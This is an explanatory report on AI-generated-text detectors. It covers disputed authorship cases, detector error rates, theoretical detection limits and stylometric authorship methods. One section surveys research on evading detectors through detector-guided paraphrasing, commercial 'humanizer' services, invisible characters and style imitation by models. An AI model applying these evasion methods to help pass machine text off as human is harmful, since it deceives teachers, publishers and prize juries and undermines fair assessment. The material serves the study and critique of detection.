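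On January 28, 2026, the Supreme Court in Nassau County, a trial court despite its name, annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to clear Newby's record (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, 2026). The court reasoned that the professor's email had undermined the accusation. It also faulted the university for not letting Newby consult an adviser, ignoring the two contrary detector results, and letting one person decide both the case and the appeal.

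The judgment does not decide who wrote Newby's essay or how accurate Turnitin is. CBS News was wrong to report that the court had found that Newby did not use AI to cheat. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record for Student*, a law firm's note for schools, treats the case as one about fair process, which is the better reading. The ruling helps students whose university ignores their evidence, but it would probably do little for a student who got a proper hearing and lost because the panel trusted the detector.

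The parents' two results were not strong evidence of human authorship, because a clean result means little unless the detector's miss rate is known. But when one detector gives 100% and two others give 0%, at least one of them is badly wrong, and a panel should try to find out which before it punishes anyone.

### *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. Hachette released it in Britain that fall and planned an American edition for spring 2026. Readers suspected AI use well before any detector result became public. According to Futurism, a Reddit post in January 2026 by someone claiming to be a book editor set off a long discussion of the prose, and a YouTube video of nearly three hours made the same case to more than a million viewers. Max Spero of Pangram then tested the book and reported that 78% of it was AI-generated.

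Hachette withdrew the novel in March, a day after the *New York Times* showed the publisher evidence of AI use (The Washington Times, 2026). The publisher said it had carried out a thorough review. It is unclear how much the 78% counted in that review. The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize* says the withdrawal followed Pangram's result, but it also followed months of reader complaints and the *New York Times* inquiry.

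Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) reports that Ballard told the *Times* her own writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used AI without her knowledge. If that is true, the public could be wrong about Ballard even if Pangram correctly flagged the text. *Shy Girl* is therefore a poor example of a false positive, though people often discuss it alongside real ones. It does show how little a writer can do once the accusation is public. Rachel Noorda, who researches the book industry, asked how authors who haven't used AI are supposed to prove it.

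An author can lose a book contract because the publisher doubts who wrote the manuscript, even if it never concludes that a machine did. The OECD's *US Publisher Cancels $2.4 Million Book Deal Over Suspected AI-Generated Content* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, describes a Macmillan imprint that dropped an unpublished novel after detectors raised suspicions. The imprint couldn't verify who had written the manuscript and worried about its copyright.

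### The Caine Prize review

In October 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with his story "The Blue Fighter". Days later, *The Atlantic* published an article by Vauhini Vara suggesting that the story was AI-generated. *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that Pangram had flagged all of the story except an excerpt from another author's poem. Kundizeza denied using AI. He also said that differences from his earlier work should not count against him, because writers change and improve over five years.

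The Pangram result led the Caine Prize to open a review on October 11, and a month later the prize announced that the award stood. The reviewers interviewed the author, the judges and the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of four Word drafts, which represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing. The prize based its decision on this evidence of how Kundizeza worked. It reported "no evidence" of generative AI and stated that detectors alone cannot reliably determine authorship.

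*The Atlantic* did not back down, telling NPR that Pangram had rated the stories of all 25 previous winners as entirely human. This is good evidence against the idea that Pangram simply mistakes African fiction for machine text, but the sample is small. Finding no errors in 25 stories is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 11% on such stories, though Pangram's record on other long texts suggests that the real rate is far lower.

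The drafts are also inconclusive. File metadata can show when someone worked on a document and for how long, but a person can spend 27 hours rearranging sentences from a chatbot. The most useful evidence would be how the wording changed from one draft to the next. The prize's statement mentions documents showing the story's development but doesn't describe that development. On the public evidence, the prize had good grounds for letting the award stand, since nobody has shown that Kundizeza used AI, though the flag remains unexplained.

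Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, called the accusations racist. NPR notes that the writers accused in this year's prize scandals were all nonwhite. They included a winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, whom a separate review cleared, and the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien, who denied using AI. The organizers of the Prix Goncourt investigated Orélien's novel and dropped it from their longlist. Brittle Paper (2026), a magazine of African literature, reported that the Goncourt winner, Philippe Jaenada, admitted the day after the award that he had used AI.

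Bias could come from the detector, which might wrongly flag one group's writing more often, or from people, who might check that group's writing more often. A low error rate cannot fix the second kind. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one story in 1,000, whoever wrote it. If readers check every prizewinning story by Black writers but only a tenth of the others, an honest Black prizewinner is ten times as likely to face a false accusation as other honest prizewinners. *The Atlantic*'s test of earlier winners is evidence only about the detector, because all of them had won the same African prize.

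### Harm without an accusation

Some writers change how they work even though no one has formally accused them of using AI. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client, who replied that several detectors had flagged it. McGraw believes she lost the job because of this, but the client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and constructions, has given up em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping that the inconsistency will look human.

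Other writers have good reason to record themselves at work. Kundizeza could show several drafts, and his publisher also had documents. Someone who keeps saving over one file would have had much less evidence to offer, however honest they were. Keeping drafts takes little effort, but a student who feels obliged to film every homework session gives up time and privacy to answer an accusation that may never come.

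Some institutions have limited detectors for these reasons. Vanderbilt University turned off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. It had submitted about 75,000 papers to Turnitin the year before, and calculated that a 1% false-positive rate would have meant around 750 wrong flags. It also objected that Turnitin did not explain how the detector reached its results. Even with the official tool off, teachers can still paste essays into free detectors, which may well be worse.

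A narrower restriction limits what a flag can lead to. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation," he told NPR. A wrongly rejected author can send the story elsewhere, which is much harder after a public charge of fraud. Universities can't easily copy this, because a failing grade for suspected AI use is already an accusation. From 2027 the Caine Prize will instead require AI declarations from publishers and shortlisted writers, give judges guidance on raising concerns, and follow a published process for reviewing them.

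### The cost of not checking

Honest writers also lose out when machine text goes undetected. *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when Clarke had to close the submission portal for a time, shutting out human authors too. If a machine-written entry wins a prize, a scholarship or a place on a degree course, someone who wrote their own goes without. These people seldom learn what happened, so they don't sue or give interviews. The Authors Guild, which is wary of detectors and has compared the climate around them to witch hunts, also warns that undetected AI writing can make readers lose trust in authors and publishers.

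Defenders of detectors can also point out that the best ones have improved greatly since 2023. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* cites the University of Chicago study by Jabarian and Imas as a reason to trust Pangram while distrusting many of its rivals. At the 0.02% false-positive rate that Emi and Spero reported in 2024, a student who submits 40 honest essays would have a 0.8% chance of ever being flagged, compared with 33% at a rate of 1%. The 0.02% is Pangram's own figure and is based on little student writing, but even at five times that rate, 96% of these students would never be flagged.

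Accusations would continue even if everyone gave up detectors. Readers suspected *Shy Girl* before Spero tested it, and Adelphi thought Newby's essay was too good for a first-year student. Hunches like these also have a false-positive rate, which hardly anyone measures. A student whose professor distrusts fluent prose might be better off if the university also ran a good detector and took a clean result seriously.

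This is a strong argument for using the few detectors with low measured error rates, but it doesn't help the people they still wrongly flag. As a detector's reputation improves, fewer honest writers will need to defend themselves, but those who do will find it harder to be believed. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still accept the Pangram result despite the review, and that anyone who disputes such a score is "seen as being, you know, anti-tech".

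## Paraphrasing, imitation and the limits of detection

Most of the miss rates reported so far are for text that went straight from a chatbot to the detector. People who want to hide their use of AI can first have another model rewrite the text, which researchers call a paraphrasing attack. The best detectors flag almost all unaltered chatbot prose, but in some tests rewriting has cut that share to a few percent. These attacks don't affect human-written text, so a flag means almost the same as before, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that a person wrote the text.

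### Why rewriting works

Human writing varies more than chatbot writing, but some texts could easily have come from either. A detector with few false positives has to let these texts pass. Paraphrasing a machine-written text changes its words and sentence structure while keeping most of its meaning, and can make it similarly hard to distinguish from human writing.

Paraphrasing AI text with a second model doesn't always make it harder to detect, because the second model adds patterns of its own. *Detecting the Machine* (2026), a comparison of many detectors, tested this by having a small language model rewrite 200 ChatGPT answers from each of two collections. Light rewriting made the answers easier to detect, since it added the small model's patterns to ChatGPT's. Heavier rewriting mostly moved the answers' scores toward the middle of the scale, without making them look clearly human.

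Rewriting aimed at a detector is more effective, and it often works on other detectors too. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is because every good detector has to learn roughly the same patterns of human writing to avoid false positives. Text that matches those patterns well enough to pass one detector will therefore probably pass others.

### Attacks and replies since 2023

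In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues built a model that rewrites whole paragraphs and tested it on text from GPT-2. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of human texts. DetectGPT detected 70.3% of the GPT-2 texts before rewriting and 4.6% after the heaviest rewriting, while GPTZero's detection rate fell from 13.9% to 1.2%. On text from the newer GPT-3.5, DetectGPT detected nothing at that threshold even before rewriting.

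The team also proposed a defense. A company would store everything its model writes and search the store for passages close in meaning to a suspect text. With 15 million stored texts, the search found 80% to 97% of the paraphrases while wrongly matching 1% of human texts. But it covers only one company's models, and the company has to keep its customers' output. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues brought the search's accuracy below 60% by paraphrasing each text five times. They also point out that a malicious teacher could ask the company's chatbot to paraphrase a student's honest essay. The store would then contain a close match, and the search would identify the essay as machine-written.

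Repeated paraphrasing largely preserved the meaning of most passages. Human raters gave 70% of the rewrites a 4 or 5 out of 5 for preserving content, though a 4 allowed small factual differences and the rewrites they rated came from only 20 original passages.

Developers responded by training detectors on rewritten text. RADAR, for example, was trained in competition with a paraphrasing model. Cheng and colleagues then used a detector's scores to guide the rewriting, and guidance from a single detector cut sensitivity by an average of 88% across eight detection methods, including two watermark tests.

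That average makes the attack look more impressive than it was, because several of the detectors were already weak. RADAR's sensitivity fell by about two-thirds, but only from 12% to 4%. The result for MAGE is more worrying, since it caught 77% of the unaltered texts but only 14% of the altered ones. The team tested no commercial detectors.

Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, applied Krishna's paraphrasing model once to texts from 11 language models. This paraphrasing now weakens most of the stronger detectors only slightly. The next table shows results from these studies, all at a false-positive rate of about 1%.

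| Study | Detector | Unaltered text caught | After one ordinary paraphrase | After repeated or steered paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadasivan and colleagues | DetectGPT | 61% | 20% | 6% |
| Sadasivan and colleagues | RoBERTa (large) | 65% | 60% | 52% |
| Cheng and colleagues | MAGE | 77% | 62% | 14% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Fast-DetectGPT | 32% | 33% | 0.3% |
| Cheng and colleagues | RADAR | 12% | 14% | 4% |
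| Shill and Nandi | Binoculars | 74% | 68% | – |
| Shill and Nandi | Fast-DetectGPT | 69% | 59% | – |

The studies used different texts, so only comparisons within a row are reliable. The results still suggest that ordinary paraphrasing no longer hides machine-written text well from detectors, but rewriting designed to fool them does. Shill and Nandi draw the same distinction and cite a 2026 attack that reduced the share of machine texts detectors caught to an average of 0.1%.

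They also paraphrased human texts, which most earlier studies had not done. At thresholds that flagged about 1% of the originals, Binoculars flagged 14% of the paraphrased versions and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%. The detectors seem to respond to the paraphrasing model's style, regardless of who wrote the original.

Disguises that change the characters in a file but not how the text looks are easier to deal with. Cleaning the text before scoring it removed most or all of their effect. Without cleaning, one kind of invisible character made Binoculars flag 62% of human texts as machine-written, so skipping this step can also lead to false accusations against honest writers.

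### Commercial detectors and rewriting services

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested Pangram and GPTZero on abstracts that Gemini 3 Flash had edited or written from scratch, before and after a commercial rewriting service reworked them. For papers from 2013 to 2015, rewriting cut Pangram's sensitivity from 81% to 1.5% and GPTZero's from 56% to 4%. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 original human abstracts from those years. A clean result on text like this is almost no evidence that a person wrote it, because each detector passed at least 96% of the rewritten machine abstracts as well as all the human ones. For the same reason, a clean result from the second detector adds little.

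The abstracts team used only one service, and results vary widely. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) analyzed the output of 11 services. On average, seven commercial detectors gave text from the least effective service a 13% probability of being human, compared with 96% for the most effective. The least effective was the one the abstracts team had used. How well a disguise works therefore seems to depend heavily on details such as the service's version and settings, the kind of text and the detector.

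Neither study shows that a text disguised this way is still worth handing in. The abstracts team did not check whether the rewritten science was still correct. Wang and colleagues checked details and found that each of the 11 services changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Many of the quoted phrases were only sample wording, but ten of the services also altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the documents. The samples were small, about 20 documents per service. A teacher who finds a misquoted source has something specific to ask the student about, though many honest students misquote sources too.

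Wang and colleagues also tested a general-purpose AI model called Jev as a detector by asking it who had produced each text. At a 5% false-positive rate, it caught 57% of rewritten passages, while four open detectors caught between 5% and 20%. The team set each detector's threshold using the same human texts it used to measure false positives, so a real user would probably get worse results. At its ordinary threshold of 0.5, Jev flagged 24% of the human passages.

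A detector can have a serious weakness and still work well in ordinary use. A journalist at the news site Indicator found a weakness in Pangram and used it to get 86% of 588 AI-written samples labelled human, but was still fairly impressed by how well the detector resisted attempts to fool it. Because the 86% rate comes from deliberately exploiting a weakness, it is not an estimate of how many machine texts Pangram misses in normal use.

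### When a model rewrites a person's draft

Many people who ask a model to rewrite something wrote the original themselves and aren't trying to hide anything. Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, used 1,800 human texts and four open language models to compare model rewrites of human text with model rewrites of the model's own text. At a 1% false-positive rate, Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of text written directly by the models and Binoculars caught 94%. When a model rewrote its own text, those rates fell to 78% and 83%. When a model rewrote a human text, they were 31% and 15%.

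Those last figures are too low for a publisher that bans AI rewriting, because the detectors miss most violations. But they are too high for a university that allows it, where the detectors wrongly flag 15% to 31% of students who use it, despite an official false-positive rate of 1%.

Commercial detectors flag edited text more often. In the study of abstracts, Gemini was prompted to improve the prose of human abstracts from 2013 to 2015, not just correct their grammar. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. After the rewriting service was used, Pangram flagged 1.5% of all the AI-edited and AI-written abstracts, and GPTZero 4%. So where AI editing is allowed, someone who openly uses AI to polish their own draft may be far more likely to face an accusation than someone who uses a rewriting service to disguise an AI-written one.

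### Imitating a particular writer

A model can also produce less recognizable text on the first attempt if it has a person's writing to imitate. Epoch AI tested this with 495 human passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 authors. The passages were all from before 2022 and were split equally among blogs, fiction and scientific papers.

Three models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each read an author's five passages and wrote a new piece in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Epoch AI then gave the same model a short, plain prompt on that subject, such as a request for a story about a lost dog. This produced 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages on matching topics, so differences in subject can't explain the results. The detectors were the versions available in June 2026, at their default settings.

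| | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 (1%) | 1 of 297 (0.3%) |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed: fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed: blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed: science | 25% | 24% | 29% |

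The detectors missed at most 1% of plainly prompted text, even from models released in 2026. Imitation raised that share to between 10% and 18%, and to about a quarter or more in scientific writing. Pangram did worst on Gemini's scientific passages, missing 16 of 33, but a sample that small gives only a rough estimate. Originality.ai had the most trouble with GPT-5.5, so the model that best evades one detector may not be the best at evading another.

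Some of the misses were "mixed" verdicts. If those counted as flags, Pangram would miss about 6% of the imitations and GPTZero about 9%.

Scientific writing is probably hard for detectors to classify because its conventions leave an author less room for a personal style. Yet Originality.ai produced only one false positive on scientific papers, and the other detectors produced none. Detectors with cautious thresholds would be expected to do this, since they don't flag most texts that could be either human or machine.

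Suppose half of a journal's submissions are AI imitations of this kind. If Pangram misses 25% of them and never flags human writing, a submission it doesn't flag still has a 20% chance of being machine-written. The writers in the study were also well known, and their work is freely available online, so some of it may have been in the detectors' training data. False-positive rates could be higher for unknown writers.

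### The best possible detector

Sadasivan and colleagues asked how well any detector could do, however clever its design. The answer depends on how far apart human and machine writing are, which they measured by total variation distance (TV), the same measure that Garland applies to individual students. For every possible text *x*, take the probability that a machine would write it and the probability that a person would, and find the difference. Then add up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halve the total:

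TV = ½ × the sum of |P(*x* | *M*) − P(*x* | *H*)| over all texts *x*

A TV of 0 means that people and machines write exactly the same texts equally often. A TV of 1 means that no text could come from both. Suppose that only four texts exist:

| Text | Probability if a person writes | Probability if a machine writes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| B | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
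| C | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| D | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

The differences add up to 80 points, so the TV is 0.4. A detector does best here by flagging C and D, the two texts that a machine is more likely to write. Its sensitivity is then 70% and its false-positive rate 30%. The gap between them is 40 points, the same as the TV, and no other choice of texts to flag gives a larger gap. The same holds for any collection of texts:

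sensitivity ≤ false-positive rate + TV

Sadasivan and colleagues turned this into a limit on AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC is also the area under the curve that shows sensitivity at each false-positive rate. By the inequality above, this curve can be no higher than the false-positive rate plus TV, and it can never go above 1. The area under that ceiling is

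AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest sensitivity at 1% false positives | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 0.595 |
| 0.2 | 21% | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 51% | 0.875 |
| 0.89 | 90% | 0.994 |

A detector can catch 90% of machine texts with 1% false positives only if the distributions of human and machine writing barely overlap. If the total variation distance between them is 0.5, even the best detector would miss about half of the machine texts at that false-positive rate, although its AUROC could be as high as 0.875.

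Nobody knows the TV for essays or news articles, because there are too many possible texts to count. But a detector's sensitivity minus its false-positive rate can't exceed the TV, so a good detector's results give a minimum. Pangram's results on plainly prompted passages therefore imply a TV close to 1 for the kinds of text Epoch AI tested. A low detection rate doesn't give a maximum. When Pangram catches 1.5% of disguised abstracts, human and machine writing may have become almost indistinguishable, or Pangram may be missing differences that a better detector could find.

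The pessimistic conclusion that many people drew from this work also assumes that TV shrinks as language models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues call this assumption intuitive but difficult to verify. Their evidence came from artificial three-token sequences and from GPT-2 models of increasing size, where larger models came closer to human text.

GPT-2 is a poor guide to modern chatbots. It was trained only to continue web text, whereas developers train chatbots further to give helpful answers, which seems to leave a recognizable style. In Shill and Nandi's tests, Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.000 on ChatGPT's text but only 0.430 on text sampled with some randomness from MPT, a less capable model. A more capable model may be better at imitating people when asked, as in Epoch AI's study, but its ordinary prose isn't necessarily harder to detect. The total variation distance (TV) between human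 and machine text could also shrink if people come to write more like models.

Krishna and colleagues object that the bound doesn't apply to their database search. They are right, because the search uses a record of what the model wrote as well as the text itself.

### More text from the same source

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the bound but reject the conclusion that detection is impossible. They argue that if human and machine writing differ at all, a detector can tell them apart given enough text. The total variation distance between the two may be 0.1 for a single post but can be close to 1 for hundreds of posts from the same account.

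A feature that appears in 55% of machine posts and 45% of human posts gives a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1. A detector that uses only this feature, with a 1% false-positive rate, catches just over 1% of machine posts when it checks a single post. If it counts the feature across 100 independent posts from one account, it catches about 38% of machine accounts at the same false-positive rate. With 400 posts, it catches about 95%.

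In general, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to

(1 / TV²) × log(1 / (1 − AUROC))

where AUROC is the accuracy the user wants. If TV halves, the detector needs four times as many samples.

The researchers also found in tests on real text that a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it was given two texts from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts still helped. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that joining unrelated posts by one author also improves detection, even if the posts make no sense together.

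The formula assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. Sentences in an essay share a topic and a style, so 50 sentences provide less evidence than 50 separate texts. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second formula for dependent samples, which requires a larger number of samples. Neither formula fits an account that mixes human and machine posts.

A bigger problem for accusations is that a person's texts resemble each other. Suppose an honest writer habitually uses the feature in 55% of their posts. After 400 posts, the detector has about a 95% chance of flagging them, just as it would a machine. The extra posts are strong evidence that this person doesn't write like the average human, but that doesn't show they used AI. The argument is therefore much more useful for finding networks of bots than for judging one student's collected essays.

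Schnell explains that the two results are compatible. Sadasivan and colleagues show what happens as human and machine writing become more alike, while Chakraborty and colleagues show how much can be done with whatever difference remains. Schnell adds that more text can't make the best possible detector worse, but that further assumptions are needed to guarantee its errors fall to zero. Real detectors also have to keep up with new models and changing habits. A teacher with one 500-word essay can't ask for 399 more, so the relevant limit in most accusations is the one for a single text.

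### What evasion does to a clean result

Suppose half of 1,000 texts are machine-written and another model has paraphrased 40% of those. A detector catches 95% of the unparaphrased machine texts and 30% of the paraphrased ones, and it wrongly flags 1% of human texts. It therefore flags 285 of the 300 unparaphrased machine texts and 60 of the 200 paraphrased ones.

| | Nobody paraphrases | 40% of machine texts are paraphrased |
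|---|---|---|
| Machine texts flagged | 475 | 345 |
| Human texts flagged | 5 | 5 |
| Flags that are right | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| Machine texts with a clean result | 25 | 155 |
| Human texts with a clean result | 495 | 495 |
| Machine share of clean results | 4.8% | 23.8% |

About 99% of flags are correct with or without paraphrasing, so someone who looks only at flags would hardly notice the difference. But paraphrasing raises the machine-written share of unflagged texts from about 5% to 24%. A publisher that wants to be 95% sure that the texts it accepts are human-written could just manage it without paraphrasing, but could be only 76% sure with it.

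The same evasion matters less where machine text is rare. If 10% of texts are machine-written, evasion raises the machine-written share of texts that pass the detector from 0.6% to 3.4%. If 90% are machine-written, that share rises from 31% to 74%, so a text that passes is probably machine-written.

The detector mostly catches people who didn't try to hide their use of a chatbot, so a university that punishes only flagged students would mostly punish the careless ones. In the example, 83% of the correctly flagged texts are plain chatbot output, and 90% of the missed ones are paraphrased.

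Evasion also distorts estimates of the base rate. The detector flags 350 of the 1,000 texts. If a researcher assumed that the detector catches 95% of machine texts and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction, they would estimate that 36% were machine-written, when the true share is 50%. A university that saw its flags fall from 480 to 350 could easily conclude that its students were using AI less.

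## Stylometry and the drift of human style

A detector compares a text with machine writing in general, while stylometry can compare it with earlier writing by its named author, which is often closer to what a teacher or editor wants to know. Before ChatGPT existed, *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) tested ways to check whether a student had written an essay by comparing it with their previous work.

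### Measuring the distance between texts

John Burrows introduced a standard measure, Delta, in 2002. It uses very common words such as "the" and "but", which people need whatever they are writing about. The analyst counts how often each word occurs in a text and converts the result to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average for a collection of similar texts:

z = (frequency in the text − average frequency) / standard deviation

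Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of two texts, ignoring signs. For *n* words, a disputed text *Q* and a candidate author *A*,

Delta(*Q*, *A*) = (1 / *n*) × the sum of |z(*Q*) − z(*A*)| over the *n* words

Real studies use a hundred words or more, but three are enough to show the method. The next table gives invented frequencies per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets.

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Disputed essay | Student's earlier essays | Chatbot's essays |
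|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 68 (+1) | 56 (−0.5) | 64 (+0.5) |
| of | 30 | 5 | 35 (+1) | 27.5 (−0.5) | 32.5 (+0.5) |
| but | 4 | 1 | 3 (−1) | 5 (+1) | 3.5 (−0.5) |

The disputed essay's distance from the student's earlier work is (1.5 + 1.5 + 2) / 3, or 1.67, while its distance from the chatbot's essays is only 0.5. The word "but" contributes most to the student's figure, even though the raw gap for "the" is six times as big as the gap for "but". This is because Delta uses z-scores to reduce the influence of very frequent words (*Automatic Authorship Attribution in the Work of Tirso de Molina*, 2023). *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) breaks down several versions of Delta word by word in this way, which would let an accused writer see which words the result depends on.

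The smallest Delta points to the most likely author on a list of candidates. This suits a study like *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026), which compares the novel with the work of several known writers. But some candidate always has the smallest Delta, even if the real author isn't on the list.

Turning the distances into probabilities doesn't solve this. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) calculates e^(−*c* × Delta) for each candidate and divides it by the total for all candidates, with *c* set to 20 to spread the results out. In the example above, this would give the chatbot a probability of almost exactly 100%, but setting *c* to 1 would give 76%. The evidence is the same in both cases, so neither figure should be presented to a misconduct panel as the chance that a machine wrote the essay.

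### From a distance to a likelihood ratio

Forensic linguists who follow the likelihood-ratio approach leave the final probability to the court. *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* (2024) uses the odds form of Bayes' rule to divide the work. The court bases its starting odds on the other evidence, and the linguist estimates how strongly the text should change them.

Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, describe how one method, LambdaG, does this. It first hides the subject matter by replacing content words with their parts of speech, so "the cow jumped over the moon" becomes "the N V over the N". It then trains a small language model on the known author's sentences and, usually, 30 more on random sentences by other people. For every token in the disputed text, it calculates

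log (P(token | author's model) / P(token | reference model))

and averages the result over the 30 reference models. The sum over all tokens is the raw score. A positive score means that the grammar is more typical of the known author than of other people.

The raw scores are far too large. A score of 4 ought to mean that the text is 10,000 times as probable if the known author wrote it as if someone else did, yet many texts score between 50 and 100. Barlow and colleagues suspect that repetition inflates the scores, because the method counts the tenth use of a habit as fully as the first. The usual correction is to run the method on many pairs of texts whose authors are known, then rescale the scores to match how often they were right. Those pairs should resemble the case in genre, length and dialect, but nobody has established how closely. The team's own correction multiplies the score by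 the share of tokens that occur only once in the text. It needs no extra pairs, and it beat the usual correction in about 45% of tests.

### Why earlier writing helps when machine text is common

When 90% of texts are machine-written, a clean result from the detector in the earlier table raises the probability of human authorship only to 52%. Suppose the text also closely matches the writer's earlier work, and such a match is 20 times as likely if they wrote the text as if a chatbot did. If the two results are independent, the probability rises to about 96%. A good match therefore gives an honest writer positive evidence, which a clean result alone hardly provides.

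However, the ratio of 20 has to compare the writer with a chatbot, while ordinary authorship methods compare the writer with other people. A student's grammar may be unusual among classmates but common in ChatGPT's essays. To address the accusation, an analyst would need to compare the student's essay with machine-written answers to the same assignment.

A person's earlier writing can also show how informative a flag is for that person. If a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 4 of the 10 essays that a student wrote under supervision, the student's false-positive rate is probably closer to 40% than to the company's average of 1%. The likelihood ratio of a new flag would then be about 2, compared with 90 for the average student. Ten essays give only a rough estimate, but it would still be more relevant to this student than the company's average.

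A mismatch in style with a student's earlier work is weaker evidence than a match. Students improve, get help from tutors and write differently for different courses, and a mismatch can't distinguish a chatbot from a human ghostwriter.

### Reference samples that already contain AI

The comparison requires enough undisputed writing in the same genre, all produced without AI. Coursework from the past few years may not qualify. *How Large Language Models Are Changing MOOC Essay Answers* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, essays in an online course became longer and less complex and used more words typical of chatbots. The researchers couldn't confirm which students had used AI, and a university that collects old essays as reference samples will have the same problem.

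Contamination of the comparison sample makes dishonest work look more authentic and honest work look less so. Suppose that a chatbot wrote half of the student's earlier essays in the three-word example. The average frequencies become 60, 30 and 4.25, and the disputed essay's distance from them drops from 1.67 to 1.08. A new essay in exactly the student's own style would be at a distance of 0.58, rather than the 0 it would have with a clean sample.

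Writing from before ChatGPT avoids this problem but is now at least four years old. Most students who started university in 2026 were about 14 when ChatGPT was released. Supervised writing is safer, but an exam answer written in an hour differs from a term paper in length, polish and use of sources, so it may be a poor match.

### Writers who edit with a model

An honest reference sample is of little use if the writer now has a model revise everything. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) trained authorship models on people's original writing, then tested whether the models could identify new messages by the same people before and after an AI assistant rewrote the messages for clarity and professionalism. The next table gives the results for LUAR, a neural model built to recognize authors.

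| Texts | Possible authors | Correct by chance | Correct before rewriting | Correct after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 50 | 2% | 82% | 15% |
| Workplace email | 20 | 5% | 71% | 19% |
| News articles | 25 | 4% | 71% | 70% |

The news result is less reassuring than it looks because each journalist covered a fixed subject, so LUAR could identify them by topic even after their style was gone. A match between two essays on the same subject could mislead a panel in the same way.

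With 20 bloggers, LUAR identified every author from eight original messages, but its accuracy on rewritten messages levelled off at around 50%, however many it had. Correcting grammar and spelling lowered accuracy much less, by 5 percentage points on the blogs for a simpler model based on short strings of letters and words. A student's work may therefore be harder to match to their earlier writing if AI polished the sentences than if it only fixed the grammar.

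In *Voice Under Revision* (Van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 300 personal stories. All three models reduced the proportion of function words, which Delta relies on, and made the vocabulary more varied. Telling them to preserve the author's voice reduced the average size of the changes by only a third. Without that instruction, Delta matched 16% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to the right original, 2% of Claude's and 0.3% of Gemini's, the last of which is no better than chance. The stories averaged only 244 words, too short for Delta to work well, which may explain some of the failures.

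### Models that imitate a person

A good match is also weaker evidence if a model can copy the writer. Jamie Starbuck, who impersonated his wife Debbie in writing, knew that she used many semicolons and used even more himself. Barlow and colleagues point out that LambdaG would count every one as evidence that Debbie was the author, which is another reason to discount repeated habits.

A language model can copy many habits at once. Epoch AI's imitations, each made from only five passages by an author, got past detectors much more often than text from plain prompts. In *Stylometric Summer?*, the blogger anotherpanacea (2026) recounts two informal tests using the work of well-known writers. The journalist Kelsey Piper reported that Claude had identified her from 125 words of unpublished writing, and readers of the commentator Richard Hanania could barely tell his articles from Claude's imitations.

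Suppose that 90% of the essays a student writes match the style of their earlier work, compared with 2% of ordinary chatbot essays. A match then has a likelihood ratio of 45 in the student's favor. But a dishonest student could have the chatbot imitate the same earlier essays that an honest student would offer as evidence. If 30% of those imitations match, the ratio falls to 3.

### Excess vocabulary in scientific papers

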